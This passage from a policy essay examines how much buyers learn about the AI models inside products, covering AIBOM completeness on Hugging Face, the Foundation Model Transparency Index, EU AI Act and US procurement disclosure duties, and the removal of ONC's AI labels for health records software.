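The lists averaged 57.0 points before penalties and 54.3 after. That average makes them look more informative than they are, because every list earns the first 20 points for details such as its own serial number. No list scored below 46.6. The best score was 68.7, shared by 269 models, many of them compressed or redistributed copies of well-known models such as Llama and Gemma.

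A field can also be filled in without giving useful information. Almost every AIBOM had a description, but only 211 descriptions went beyond placeholder text. The researchers warn users not to assume an AIBOM is complete just because it exists.

Some of the gaps probably come from the generator. The metrics field was empty in every list, but Hugging Face has a place for evaluation metrics, and it is hard to believe that none of the 97,940 models had any. The researchers acknowledge that how the generator extracts information may affect which fields appear. Publishers are responsible for some gaps too. The lists recorded technical limitations for 49% of models whose pages linked to a research paper and named a dataset, compared with 7% of models whose pages did neither. The same generator produced both groups of lists, so the difference probably reflects how much the publishers had written.

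Disclosure is easiest for open models because anyone can run the generator on their public files without permission. With a closed model such as Corvus 3, the vendor depends on what the provider chooses to tell it. Even for open models, the study's results include no field for the parent model, and Cursor's customers would have needed that field to learn about Kimi K2.5.

### What model providers publish

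The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the companies that make the models, including those that keep their weights closed, out of 100 for what they disclose about building a model, the model itself and its use after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added indicators and several companies, so part of the fall may come from a harder test and a different group. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can meet nearly all of the criteria and still operate commercially. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

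Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use their models after release, including the effects of that use. Information about use after release matters most to a vendor choosing a model. If a provider knew that its model often misread receipts in other companies' products, Tallyhouse would want to know before building on that model. When a provider publishes nothing about use after release, each vendor has to discover such problems separately.

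Open developers, which publish their models' weights, tend to be more transparent than closed ones, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. But Meta and DeepSeek, two major open developers, disclose little. A vendor can download, inspect and test an open model's files, but they contain no record of how the model has performed in other companies' products.

The index measures what companies tell the public. A large vendor may learn more under a confidentiality agreement, and European law now entitles vendors to some documentation, but their customers benefit only if the vendors pass this information on.

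### Who receives the information the law requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must help them understand what the model can and cannot do. An annex sets the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, size, licence and, where applicable, information about its training data. The annex does not list error rates. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless their model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

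A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds a standard form for this information. Companies that sign its transparency chapter agree to keep the form up to date and to answer vendors' requests for more information, normally within 14 days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and Meta refused.

Neither Article 53 nor the code gives the buyer of a finished product a right to see this documentation. If Marta's employer had built its own expense assistant on Corvus 3, it could have asked Halden for the documentation. Because it bought the assistant from Tallyhouse, it has to hope that Tallyhouse asked for the documentation, read it and is free to share it. The provider must also publish a summary of the content used for training, which the employer can read. That summary might interest a newspaper that suspects its articles were used, but it won't show how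 the assistant treats two taxi fares of the same price.

Other laws and rules also send most of the information to someone other than the buyer:

| Duty | Who receives the information | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53: model documentation | Companies building on the model; regulators on request | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |
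| AI Act, Article 53: summary of training content | The public | The same |
| AI Act, Article 13: instructions for high-risk systems, including accuracy | The organisation using the system | Applies from December 2027 for uses such as recruitment |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act: SBOM | The manufacturer keeps it; regulators can request it | Applies from 11 December 2027 |
| US federal software purchases: SBOM | An agency, if it asks | Each agency decides |
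| US federal purchases of large language models: model card or similar document | The agency | Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by March 2026 |

Article 13 comes closest to what a buyer needs because it covers the finished system and requires the vendor to state its accuracy. Once it applies, it will help employers choose recruitment software. But it will probably not cover Marta's expense assistant, since checking receipts is not one of the Act's high-risk uses.

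The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. It requires manufacturers to produce a machine-readable SBOM that covers at least the product's top-level components, meaning those it uses directly. Manufacturers may give the SBOM to customers but don't have to. Software that customers use entirely over the internet is mostly outside the Act, and so are many of the products that contain rented models. A vendor might also decide that a model on another company's servers is not a component of its product.

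In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew a requirement for US federal agencies to collect signed statements from software makers about their security practices. It left each agency to decide what evidence to request. An agency can still require a software bill of materials (SBOM) in its contracts.

A separate memo from December 2025 requires vendors of large language models to give agencies an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. The memo implements a presidential order against ideological bias in AI, so an agency would have to ask separately how often a product misreads invoices. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which runs many of the government's shared purchasing contracts, proposed a clause that would make contractors disclose the AI systems they use to perform a contract. With such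 a clause in place, some contractors might not have had to search for Claude, because they would already have had an inventory.

### The labels in health records software

American hospitals have had a stronger form of disclosure since January 2025. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies health records software. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. Under ONC's rules, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as an alert for *sepsis* (a life-threatening reaction to infection), had to show users 31 "source attributes". Those listed in Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) include who built and funded the tool, the data it learned from, its intended patients, its known risks and its performance.

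The duty covered tools made by another company if the vendor supplied them as part of its own product. The rule therefore covered arrangements in which assurance laundering can occur, and it required the vendor to provide evidence about the tool itself. Unlike the G7 list, the label included performance information. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the label to a nutrition label.

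An invented example shows how a hospital could use one. Suppose the label on a sepsis alert states that the tool catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients, and that the developer tested it in a hospital where 10% of the monitored patients had sepsis. A second hospital, where only 2% do, is thinking of buying it:

| For every 1,000 patients | Developer's test hospital | Second hospital |
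|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 14% |

If the tool performs as the label states, about six in seven alerts at the second hospital would be false. The purchasing committee could work this out before signing and either choose another tool or plan for the extra checks. The same figures are of little use to a nurse who receives an alert in the middle of the night, so the label's usefulness depends on the reader.

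### The decision to remove them

ONC proposed in the Federal Register (2025) on 29 December 2025 to drop the source attributes, along with a duty on vendors to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Its main reasons were:

- **Use.** Vendors reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to read the attributes. ONC had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one.
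- **Benefits.** ONC had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis tools alone. It had since found no published research showing that the labels improved how hospitals chose or used AI.
- **Fairness.** The rule applied to certified vendors but not to the many other technology companies that sell similar tools to hospitals.
- **Innovation.** Vendors described the requirements as a burden that slowed the development of AI. A presidential order from January 2025 had also told agencies to review rules of this kind.

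There is little evidence on use. ONC relied on a lack of published evidence and cited no count of how often users opened the attributes. The vendors' report about clinicians came from a letter of April 2025, less than four months after the rule took effect, and the vendors did not want to be bound by the rule. ONC judged after one year that the benefits were not appearing, although the savings estimate covered ten years and a hospital may take most of a year to choose a single tool.

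The fairness complaint is more persuasive, and it matters to buyers as well as vendors. If a hospital compared its records vendor's sepsis alert with one from an uncertified company, only the records vendor would have had to provide a label.

Hospitals wanted to keep the labels. The American Hospital Association, which has nearly 5,000 members, said in *AHA Comments on ASTP/ONC Health Care Technology Interoperability Proposed Rule* (2026) that hospitals had told it the requirement was one of the few sources of information on AI that helped them buy and introduce tools. WEDI, a health technology group, had heard that physicians found it valuable. These reports are no stronger evidence than the vendors'. The hospital association gave no figures and did not describe any hospital that had rejected a tool because of its label.

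ONC issued the final rule on 26 October 2026. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the office removed 14 of its 60 certification criteria, after proposing to remove 34. It still went ahead with removing the AI labels, as Pennic (2026) confirms in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The $1.55 billion is the department's estimate of the savings from the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the labels cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the makers of health records software, welcomed several of the changes but didn't mention the labels.

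The requirement ends on 28 December 2026, just under two years after it began. According to the blog Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of commenters on the labels opposed removing them, and some said the main readers were hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams. ONC acknowledged that transparency was valuable but argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for federal rules against discrimination. The blog objects that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review, and advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts and request them again whenever the model changes. Small clinics may lack the bargaining power to get such a term.

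### Unread, or never usable

This evidence can support doubts about the value of disclosure. Publishers leave most of the important fields empty even when nothing prevents them from filling them in, and the average transparency score has fallen. The health rule required much fuller information, but its critics could say that hardly anyone read it. On this view, a more detailed AIBOM would add to vendors' paperwork without helping buyers.

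Supporters of disclosure can reply that no rule has yet given buyers usable information for long enough to judge whether it helps. An AIBOM doesn't have to include the product's error rate. The documentation required by Article 53 goes to the vendor rather than the buyer, and Article 13 does not apply yet. The health labels included performance information, but the rule exempted many competing tools, and ONC gave weight to whether clinicians read the labels during care, after the decision to buy.

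Medicare's trial of AI for approving treatments gives an idea of what more usable information might look like, though the figures became public only through a lawsuit. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of the records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained in that suit, the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or about 58%. This isn't quite an error rate, because a cautious system might be designed to leave doubtful cases to people, but it would help a buyer judge how much human review the system needs.

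The evidence fits both readings, since people may ignore information because they don't want it or because it doesn't help them. Counts of who opened the health labels, by job, would answer part of the question. The sceptics' case would be much stronger if purchasing teams had rarely opened them either. If those teams had opened them often, it would still be unclear whether the labels changed what they bought.

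A trial with hospital purchasing committees could test whether disclosure gives buyers usable information. Each committee would choose between two sepsis alerts, one of which produces far more false alarms in hospitals like theirs. Half the committees would receive only the vendors' sales material. The other half would also receive a page on each tool, in the same format, listing its error rates for that kind of hospital. If 50% of the first group and 70% of the second chose the better tool, about 90 committees in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false positive.

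A gain of that size would suggest that disclosure has failed so far because of what the rules required and who received the disclosures. If the committees had the page and still chose no better, the format would be hard to blame, and buyers would do better to focus on testing.

The end of the federal requirement also allows a rougher comparison, because from 28 December some hospitals will demand the attributes by contract and others will go without them. If the hospitals that demand them later reject or switch off more faulty tools, that would be some evidence that disclosure helps, although hospitals careful enough to demand the attributes may also be better at finding faults without them.
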